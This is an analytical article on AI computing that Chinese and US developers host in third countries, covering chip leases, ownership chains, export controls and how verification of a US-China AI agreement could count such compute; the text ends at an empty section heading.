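# AI computing hosted in third countries by US and Chinese developers, and how verification could account for it

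## What verification has to establish, and why the location of computing matters

AI developers in the United States and China train and run some of their models on chips in other countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. If the US and China ever agreed to limit large AI projects, someone would have to verify that both complied, and checks made only in those two countries would miss the computing abroad. To account for it, verifiers would have to know which chips are where, who owns them, who uses them and for what purpose.

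A Chinese developer might rent several thousand AI chips, designed by an American company, in a Malaysian data center run by a cloud company from the region. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a roughly similar lease in Malaysia. In this example, Malaysia is the host state because the data center is on its territory, and China is the home state because the developer has its headquarters there. The cloud company is the operator, whether or not it owns the chips. The developer is the tenant and pays for remote access, which means its engineers send work over a network to machines they never possess.

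Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap the size of training runs. The verifier, which could be a government, an international body or an auditor, wants to know whether the developer's runs in Malaysia stayed under the cap. If the cluster were in China, the Chinese government could open the building, summon the staff and order the company to hand over its records. No single government can do all of that in Malaysia. China has power over the developer, but the building is under the power of the Malaysian government, which has not signed the agreement. The operator hasn't signed it either, and may have other customers whose work the verifier has no reason to examine.

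### Why proposals count computing

Most of what goes into an AI model is easy to hide. Code, training data and the finished model are all files, and a file can cross a border in minutes. Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs the models, is bulky by comparison. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers, and several of them depend on physical traces. Chips give off heat that infrared satellite images can pick up. They draw power, which shows in grid data. They also pass through customs, so a surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need would be suspicious. (A declared facility is a data center whose existence and contents someone has reported to the verifier.)

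These traces are coarse. Wasil and colleagues think a good measurement of the energy reaching a site would give a reasonable estimate of the operations performed there, but they warn that it may catch only large violations. An evader could put the data center underground, pump its heat into a lake, spread the chips over several smaller sites or use older ones. All of this gets harder as the project grows, which is one reason to focus an agreement on the largest projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its lower limit at thousands of AI chips working for multiple months.

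Two units recur in this field. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how large a training run is. With round figures:

10,000 chips × 400 trillion FLOP per second × 2.5 million seconds (29 days) = 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about what the most powerful models of 2024 needed, by the estimate that Wasil and colleagues give. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure of chip power in US export controls: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers that the chip processes. For a chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

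1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

Both calculations use the same hypothetical chip. The first is based on the chip reaching 40 percent of its rated speed, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

TPP describes the hardware and stays the same whether the chip is busy or idle, whereas FLOP accumulate with use. A verifier who has counted the chips in a cluster therefore knows the most computing it could have done, but little else. Ten thousand of these chips at full rated speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. The tenant could have spent that year on one very large training run, a dozen runs of the size above, or answering chatbot queries. A cap on training runs would apply quite differently to these uses, but the chip count is the same for all three.

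Location verification is technical evidence that a particular chip is in or near the place its owner declares. Workload verification is evidence that the computing done on a cluster was what its user declared. Every chip in the Malaysian cluster could pass location verification while the cluster was running a forbidden project.

### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues offer the most useful breakdown of the problem in a RAND working paper, which draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed. They split verification into four tasks, two for the computing that developers declare and two for the computing they don't.

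1. Check that declared uses are reported accurately. The developer states which models it trained and what outputs they produced, and the verifier confirms that they came about as claimed. When the cluster is abroad, much of the evidence (job logs, power readings) sits with an operator that the developer's home state cannot command.
2. Check that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. An agreement might demand, for instance, that a model pass tests of how far it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction before its developer deploys it widely. A foreign location probably changes least here, because the tests can run on any trusted machine that holds the model, though the tenant and the host state may both have views on moving it.
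3. Check that known clusters have no undeclared uses. The declared work has to add up to what the chips could have done. A commercial operator abroad may rent to customers of several nationalities, so the sum only balances if the verifier learns something about tenants who fall outside the agreement altogether.
4. Check that no hidden clusters exist, including large collections of chips scattered over many sites. Foreign locations widen the search from two territories to every country that can import chips and power them.

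A compute account links the four. It records the place, owner, user and use of every large block of computing. An account limited to computing inside the United States and China could be completely accurate and still omit the run that mattered, if that run took place in a third country.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually cover all four tasks through six largely independent layers of evidence, from features built into chips to whistleblower programs. But they expect evaders to find ways around the technical layers until research has advanced much further. They also distinguish verifying compliance with a rule from judging whether the rule is good. A verifier might prove that a model was trained with fewer than an agreed number of operations, but the model could still be dangerous.

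The biggest problem a foreign cluster poses for the existing proposals is consent. Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs. Methods such as satellite imagery and customs data analysis need no one's cooperation. Chip-based methods, such as automatic location tracking, need agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers. Inspections need approval from the nation under suspicion, and the scheme assumes that this nation also controls the site. China does not control the site of the cluster in Malaysia, so it could sincerely agree to an inspection but have no authority to admit inspectors. Malaysia, which is not under suspicion, could refuse on grounds of sovereignty or its customers' privacy, or it could admit inspectors whom China would rather keep out.

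### Export controls do a different job

The United States already polices chips abroad through export controls, which it writes, enforces and can change alone. A verification arrangement, by contrast, is a set of declarations, inspections and technical checks that the parties agree on to establish whether each is keeping its commitments. Export controls let the United States learn something about Chinese computing without having to give China any information in return, so China does not learn what American developers are running in Japan or the Gulf.

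The two instruments do rely on some of the same facts. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern as a precedent for tracking AI hardware. Under this program, the US State Department checks on commercial arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Those checks show who holds an item and where, which an AI verifier would also need to know. But the US government runs them for its own purposes, and another government would have to trust the results it reports.

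Verification and export controls also pull the tenant in opposite directions. Verification depends on the Chinese developer declaring its foreign cluster, but an export control that forbids or restricts the lease gives the developer a strong reason not to declare it, or to rent through someone else. A company seems unlikely to report a cluster to a joint US-Chinese body if the American half of that body could punish its supplier for providing it.

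Verification could allow a trade in which Chinese developers get access to chips in exchange for disclosing how they use them. Baker and colleagues note that country-wide bans on chip exports block harmless uses along with military ones, and that if buyers could prove what they did with the chips, American firms might sell more of them without giving up the security aim. American policy in late 2026 was moving the other way. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to a Chinese state media report, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US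 relations* (2026).

### Where the talks stand

The two governments are still talking about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they held a first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. With the visit, they announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other.

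The two accounts even use different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the official texts, in which the White House describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". American officials now say "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, a usage that President Trump introduced. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, but the White House uses its term for AI in general.

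*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing the American aims on 10 November, expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. This comes closer than anything else the governments have said to one of the four tasks, checking that models have the required properties. It still falls far short, because exchanging testing practices gives neither side a right to test the other's models. The incident channel is no substitute for that right, because nothing announced so far lets one government check what the other leaves unreported.

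Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who were among the officials with Trump, ran departments that had helped draft that week's chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The same article recalls a narrower agreement from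 November 2024, between Xi and President Biden, that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), a report from the American public radio network NPR, found no further details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. If that became policy, it would slow the growth of American computing in third countries but would not restrict Chinese computing there. VOA reports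 that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That makes an international inspectorate hard to imagine under him, though he might still accept a bilateral deal.

By early December there was little sign of follow-up. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the White House had promised the next exchange by November. However, Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. At a Hong Kong forum covered in the article, Gong Ke, director of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must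 report. Those are early steps, and no published US-Chinese text limits AI computing, provides for checking it or mentions data centers in third countries. The two sides would soon have another chance to make progress, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that the two presidents' next meeting, their fourth of the year, was only days away.

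## How Chinese developers use chips outside China

Chinese AI developers typically rent advanced chips abroad from a non-Chinese company, which buys the chips and installs them in a data center outside China. *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (Irish Times, 2025, reprinted from the Financial Times) describes this as the usual form of lease. Such leases complied with US export controls at the time.

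The developer is the last in a chain of up to five companies, and each of the others knows part of what a verifier would need.

### From the chip designer to the tenant

The supply chain usually starts with Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips in most of these deals. Nvidia sells its processors to a server maker, and after that it doesn't own them or have access to the building where they end up. It still learns a good deal about where they are going. Its field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner receives any products, according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. In that deal, Nvidia also knew that ByteDance would be the tenant and did not object. But selling the chips doesn't let Nvidia see what a tenant later computes on them.

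The server maker builds the processors into racks, which are cabinets of linked machines, and owns them until it sells them. It knows who the buyer is and often where the racks will be installed. Aivres, a Silicon Valley company, was the server maker in two of the best-known deals, ByteDance's in Malaysia and one by the startup INF Tech in Indonesia. According to PC Gamer, a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2023, so Chinese companies can partly own the supplier as well as rent the servers.

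Ownership of the chips then passes to a regional company, often a "neocloud" that specializes in buying Nvidia chips and renting out their capacity. In the ByteDance deal, the owner is Aolani Cloud, which a group of investors set up in late 2023 under a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani has said that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. As the operator, Aolani signs the contract with the tenant, so it knows at least the name on it. It also runs the machines, so it is in a better position to see the workload than anyone except the tenant. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that cloud providers have the technical means to monitor what their customers run but generally say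 that they don't, partly to protect privacy.

A lender can require a chip operator to monitor its tenants. The British neocloud Nscale rents chips in Norway to a ByteDance subsidiary, and it bought AI chips partly with a $105 million loan from the bank Macquarie. Because of the link to ByteDance, Macquarie required Nscale to monitor how the subsidiary used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. This is good evidence that an operator can monitor a Chinese tenant when a contract requires it, but monitoring for export violations might not show how large a training run was.

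The building may belong to yet another company. In a colocation data center, the landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and the cloud company brings its own machines. The landlord can enter the building and read the electricity meter, but its contract is with the cloud company. An analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research said in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing.

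The tenant uses the chips under a contract, without owning them or having physical access to them, but it knows exactly what its jobs compute. The name on the contract may not reveal who the tenant is. ByteDance rents in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd. Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, reportedly rents in Japan through NowNaw, an intermediary in Tokyo. An inspector who saw only the operators' customer lists could mistake Spring and NowNaw for ordinary Asian companies.

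Host governments may know less than any of these companies. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told a newspaper in November 2026 that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. The MBSB analyst said that Malaysia had never required operators to disclose these details and that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

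### The main deals and where they stand

The status column reflects the latest reports available as of early December 2026. The B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the US government does not allow into China. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation.

| Tenant | Operator and place | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | H100s, number undisclosed | In use since February 2025 |
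| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Planned; number delivered undisclosed |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | In use |
| ByteDance | Indonesia, operator undisclosed | Over 7,000 B200s | In talks |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300, in GB200 racks | In use in late 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 5,000 B200s | In use in late 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Australia | First 10,000 B300s | On order in December 2025 |
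| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Due in early 2027 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | Canceled |
| Moonshot | Europe, operator undisclosed | 8,000 or more Blackwells | Talks; no deal reported |

ByteDance and Aolani plan to deploy about 500 racks of 72 chips each, and the Wall Street Journal's sources put the hardware cost above $2.5 billion. When the newspaper reported the plan in 2026, an Aolani spokesperson said the company was operating roughly $100 million worth of hardware, so it would have to grow about 25-fold. Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was funding the expansion, although initial payments had reportedly gone through.

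It is hard to tell how far the plan has progressed. In September 2026 Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia under which it expects to install 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000, which implies that about 26,000 were already installed or on order. Those could include most of ByteDance's B200s or hardly any, because Aolani described its customers only as AI companies, enterprises, startups and institutions across Southeast Asia. The agreement also involves revenue sharing and credit support, so Nvidia seems to keep a financial interest in these chips after selling them. A month later Aolani (2026) signed non-binding letters of intent for 500 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia, to come online from the second half of 2027. The company put its existing commitments there at about 80 megawatts.

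The strongest evidence about ByteDance comes from Norway. When Nscale applied to list its shares in the United States, the supporting documents included a loan agreement with Macquarie that named ByteDance's subsidiary as a significant customer. The subsidiary accounted for $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. Few other leases are supported by a document of this kind.

INF Tech is a much smaller company, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. It uses 32 racks in Jakarta, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation covered in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the racks from Aivres for around $100 million after securing INF Tech as the customer. PC Gamer wrongly reported that the chips "made their way to China" when they are in Indonesia.

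Some analysts doubt that leases of this size matter. Tan relays the argument that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too strong for the models of 2024. At 400 trillion operations per second each, the speed assumed earlier for the hypothetical chips, 2,300 chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. The argument is more plausible for the largest training runs of late 2026, which presumably need far more computation.

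Tencent's agreement with the Japanese company Datasection, often reported as 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion, appears to consist of two contracts for two kinds of chip. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a first contract of July 2025, worth $406 million, for a site near Osaka with 5,000 B200s. The hardware arrived that August. A second contract, worth $800 million, covers a site in Sydney, for which Datasection announced a first batch of 10,000 B300s in December. The two contracts add up to the reported totals, but two-thirds of the chips were for Australia, and only the Osaka site was running. Datasection has not confirmed that its "large customer" is Tencent. It can end the contracts if the United States changes its rules on China, and it expected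 to find new customers easily, with work stopping for perhaps only a week or so. The US rule of November 2026 looks like such a change, but it is unclear whether Datasection has used the clause.

Tencent's largest lease, which never took effect, was for about 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle. The Business Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026) reports that the five-year deal, agreed in 2026, covered several data centers in Southeast Asia and was worth an estimated $7 billion, with about 30 percent paid up front. That is about $1.60 per chip per hour, compared with roughly $2.80 on a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, by then an old chip. Because the price was so low, Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* suggests that the chips were probably Hoppers, the generation that includes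 the H100, bought in bulk.

Oracle then canceled the contract after US officials raised concerns about it, the Financial Times reported on 4 November. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Reuters could not verify the lease or the cancellation. If the reports are right, officials from both countries pressed the companies over a deal that was still legal. Oracle remains a large supplier to ByteDance and has several data centers for it in Malaysia, according to The Insider's *FT*, another Russian summary of the Financial Times' reporting.

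Tencent is set to take a smaller lease in Indonesia, at a data center Nscale expects to complete in early 2027. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Nscale's agreements with Chinese customers cover at least 30 megawatts and are worth around $3 billion. ByteDance uses a site in Iceland as well as the one in Norway. Nscale has also discussed a lease with Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group.

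Alibaba's overseas computing is harder to document than that of any other large tenant. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, but they gave no site, operator or number of chips. The newspaper has since described the two companies as the biggest clients of the region's data centers.

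Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, spent part of 2026 trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) cites four unnamed CNBC sources, none of whom said that a deal had closed. Three said that Moonshot wanted Blackwell chips, and one of those three mentioned talks about clusters of 8,000 or more. One of the four said that the proposed terms required Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 percent more up front than a non-Chinese customer. Operators and their financiers wanted protection in case the US government banned such leases.

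The talks continued after the White House publicly accused Moonshot in July. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used such hardware in Thailand, potentially for training (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot did not respond at the time. It has since denied a separate charge that it copied capabilities from an American model.

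### Chinese-run data centers abroad

Some Chinese companies also operate their own data centers abroad. Alibaba opened its sixth Malaysian data center in November 2026, and ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) links the launch to a bet on replacing foreign AI chips. Tencent Cloud plans up to three groups of data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, to serve companies in Malaysia (Tencent Cloud, 2026). ByteDance is considering a second phase of its data center project at the Brazilian port of Pecém, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

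At these sites, one corporate group can be the operator, the tenant and perhaps the owner of the chips. That removes some of the confusion about which company fills which role, and China's government has authority over the parent company, though the building is in another country. The US government has also moved to stop foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips directly, which makes it difficult to fill such a site with them. If Alibaba does switch to Chinese chips, US export rules would have much less effect on its data centers, but a verifier would still have to count them.

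The distinction between renting and owning chips is not always clear. An Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, according to company filings cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The loan does not make Alibaba the owner of Speedmatrix's chips, but it gives Alibaba an interest that a register of chip owners would miss.

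### Why the work goes abroad

Chinese developers lease chips abroad for training mainly because of export controls. The Financial Times' sources said that training abroad increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese chips can increasingly handle inference (answering users' requests with a finished model), but they are not yet good enough for training large models.

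In January 2026, Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s, a Hopper chip, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder. By November it was blocking H200s at the border to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Blocking these imports gives developers another reason to rent Nvidia chips outside China, which may be why the Guangdong officials went to see Tencent.

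Renting in the United States was legal too, at least when Tan wrote in May 2026. He thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer third countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence inside the United States. If so, a Chinese tenant might see an international inspection abroad as giving American observers the access it had tried to avoid.

The companies also have customers abroad. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It intends to use the Aolani cluster for research and to serve customers around the world. Two of CNBC's sources said Moonshot was interested in Europe mainly to serve users, while a third knew of interest in training clusters. A contract signed before the chips arrive may not establish whether the tenant will use them for developing models or serving users.

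A developer can also reach foreign users without renting chips. Moonshot has been in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from its Kimi K3 model. According to a report on Euronext, the unresolved issues included data access and auditing token usage (the number of text units the model processes). Under such a deal, the American companies would run the model and would presumably hold the records of its use.

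Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so when a Chinese client wants a model customized on its own data, the training has to happen in China.

Power and land explain why Chinese developers chose Malaysia better than they explain why those developers went outside China at all. Singapore stopped issuing permits for new data centers between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of energy, and its quotas for them are still small. Industrial electricity in Malaysia costs half as much as in Singapore or less, and the Malaysian government offers tax breaks and quicker permits, according to a ServerNews summary of DigiTimes reporting.

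DeepSeek is the reported exception. People with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that it trained in China, using a large stock of Nvidia chips it had built up before the export bans. It was also working with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters, to develop the next generation of Chinese AI chips. In late 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was also using thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder. Even if that is true, the training took place in China.

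Smuggling chips is different from renting them, although reports on both mention the same countries and some of the same companies. Rented chips stay in the host state, but smuggled chips end up in China, so a verifier would have to look for them in China's domestic count. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China, but no court has convicted them. The alleged route was a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

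### How much computing this adds up to

No public figure covers all the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Individual reports add up to about 9,600 Blackwells in use by ByteDance in Norway, INF Tech in Jakarta and Tencent in Osaka. The plans with Aolani, Datasection in Sydney and Nscale in Indonesia would add about 52,000. The total number of chips in use is probably well above 9,600, because that count leaves out Aolani's H100s, whatever Aolani has installed since early 2026, ByteDance's sites with Oracle and everything that Alibaba rents.

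Power capacity gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips ByteDance could run in Johor. DigiTimes expects the company's planned data-center capacity there to reach 960 megawatts by 2027. Aolani's figures imply about 2 kilowatts per chip. So do Nscale's in Indonesia, where Tencent's 6,000 chips take up nearly half of an initial 24 megawatts, according to Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*. At that rate, 960 megawatts could power about 480,000 chips. ByteDance will surely have fewer, because data centers in Malaysia also run social media and online shopping, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) notes, and the 2027 plan may be delayed or scaled back.

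Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-center projects were operating in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), though 117 is often given as the number of data centers in the country. Estimates of the Chinese share are less precise. Tan expects the Southeast Asian data-center market to exceed $30 billion by 2030 and writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing in contracts of five to seven years, but he does not say how much.

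Most public information about individual tenants comes from unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and CNBC. Dozens of other outlets repeat these reports, which can make a single source look like many. Company documents support some of the reporting. Nscale's loan agreement names the tenant, and Datasection's announcements confirm sums and chip counts without naming one. The Oracle lease, by far the largest in the table, had no such support.

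### The rush of November 2026 and the new US rule

In early November, Chinese companies hurried to reserve chips abroad. A spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made them fear that Congress would pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access to restricted chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives had passed the bill in January, and it was pending in the Senate. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report AsiaOne carried on 12 November, that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity, other companies had contacted data-center operators, and smaller AI labs were considering the same. None of the three described a signed contract, so the rush may have produced few leases. Nvidia had also told its buyers that it would stop selling to any that rented more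 than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit.

The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions instead. Its rule took effect on 19 November and requires licenses where a data center gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Every lease in the table with a known chip count exceeds that threshold. Operators that already serve such tenants have until about mid-February 2027 to get a license, so a developer that was training in Malaysia in October could probably still train there in December.

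New deliveries were affected first. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, and that operators there had a deadline but no instructions on how to apply. Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian company with data-center interests, fell 10.4 percent on 26 November. Tencent's Indonesian lease looks exposed for two reasons. It is far above the threshold, and Indonesia is one of five countries to which advanced chips now need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, while Nscale is British.

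According to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, most analysts think Malaysia has the most to lose because it gained the most from the region's data centre building boom. However, analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank in Kuala Lumpur expect demand for data centres to remain strong but shift toward American customers, including cloud companies that have trouble building at home.

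## How US developers use data centers outside the United States

American developers use data centers abroad to get electricity, building permits and investors' money, and to reach customers. Export controls don't push them abroad, because they can buy Nvidia's best chips at home. Their foreign computing takes three main forms, which differ in who owns the chips, who controls access and which government can shut the site down or inspect it.

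### Who owns the chips and who can get in

The simplest arrangement is a US cloud company's own "region", a group of data centers that serves one part of the world. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud all have infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026). At such a site, the American company normally owns the chips, employs the staff and decides which customers get an account. The host state can send inspectors or police to the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that it may also have legal powers to make the company disclose data or change how it operates. The US government can't enter without the host's permission, but it can give orders to the parent company, which can switch off the machines over the network.

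In the second form, a foreign partner builds a campus and US firms operate the computing inside it. The leading example is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The partner controls who enters the building, the American operator controls who can log in, and either might own the chips. The host state can close the site or cut its power, and the US government can block further chip deliveries or order the American firms to stop work there.

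The third form is a lease from a foreign provider. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has signed a 20-year lease on a planned data center in Point Tupper, Nova Scotia, which EverWind Fuels will finance, build and own, according to CityNews' *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through on data centre tax* (2026). Under a lease on a building, either the tenant or the provider may own the chips. If the provider owns them, the US government has authority only over the tenant. The government could order Anthropic to stop a job or hand over its records, but it would need Canada's help to make EverWind give access to the site.

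A promise by Washington to accept inspections would therefore be worth most at the first kind of site and least at the third.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The best-known project began with an agreement that the US and UAE governments announced during President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025. The agreement included a 5-gigawatt AI campus and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

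Chinese tenants' projects in Malaysia and Indonesia imply a power demand of about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, each year's delivery of 500,000 chips would need 1 gigawatt, and five years of deliveries would fill the 5-gigawatt campus.

Stargate UAE is only the first phase of the campus, though people often confuse the two, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster priced at $30 billion. The later phases were still only planned in late October 2026.

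Even the first phase is mostly unfinished. Its builders promised an initial 200 megawatts for 2026. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that in May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first chips had reached the country and the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". Three months later an executive at Khazna Data Centers, which is building the site, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment. He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). In October The National found it unclear how far the work had progressed. None of these accounts shows any part of the 200 megawatts in use, and most reports of progress come from the builder or the Emirati government.

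If the 200 megawatts come online, they could power about 100,000 chips. That is roughly ten times the number of Blackwells that Chinese tenants use abroad, according to individual reports. At the speed assumed earlier for the hypothetical chips, 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

Khazna belongs to G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the whole project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, so the company is hard to separate from the host state. G42's partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. That sounds mainly like inference for local users, but the same chips could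 train models.

Microsoft is not among the partners The National lists for Stargate UAE, but it owns a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and has a seat on its board, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. It is also spending on its own infrastructure in the country, with a total commitment of $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029. A verifier who examined only the Stargate campus would miss the chips in Microsoft's own infrastructure.

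### Chip licenses and security conditions

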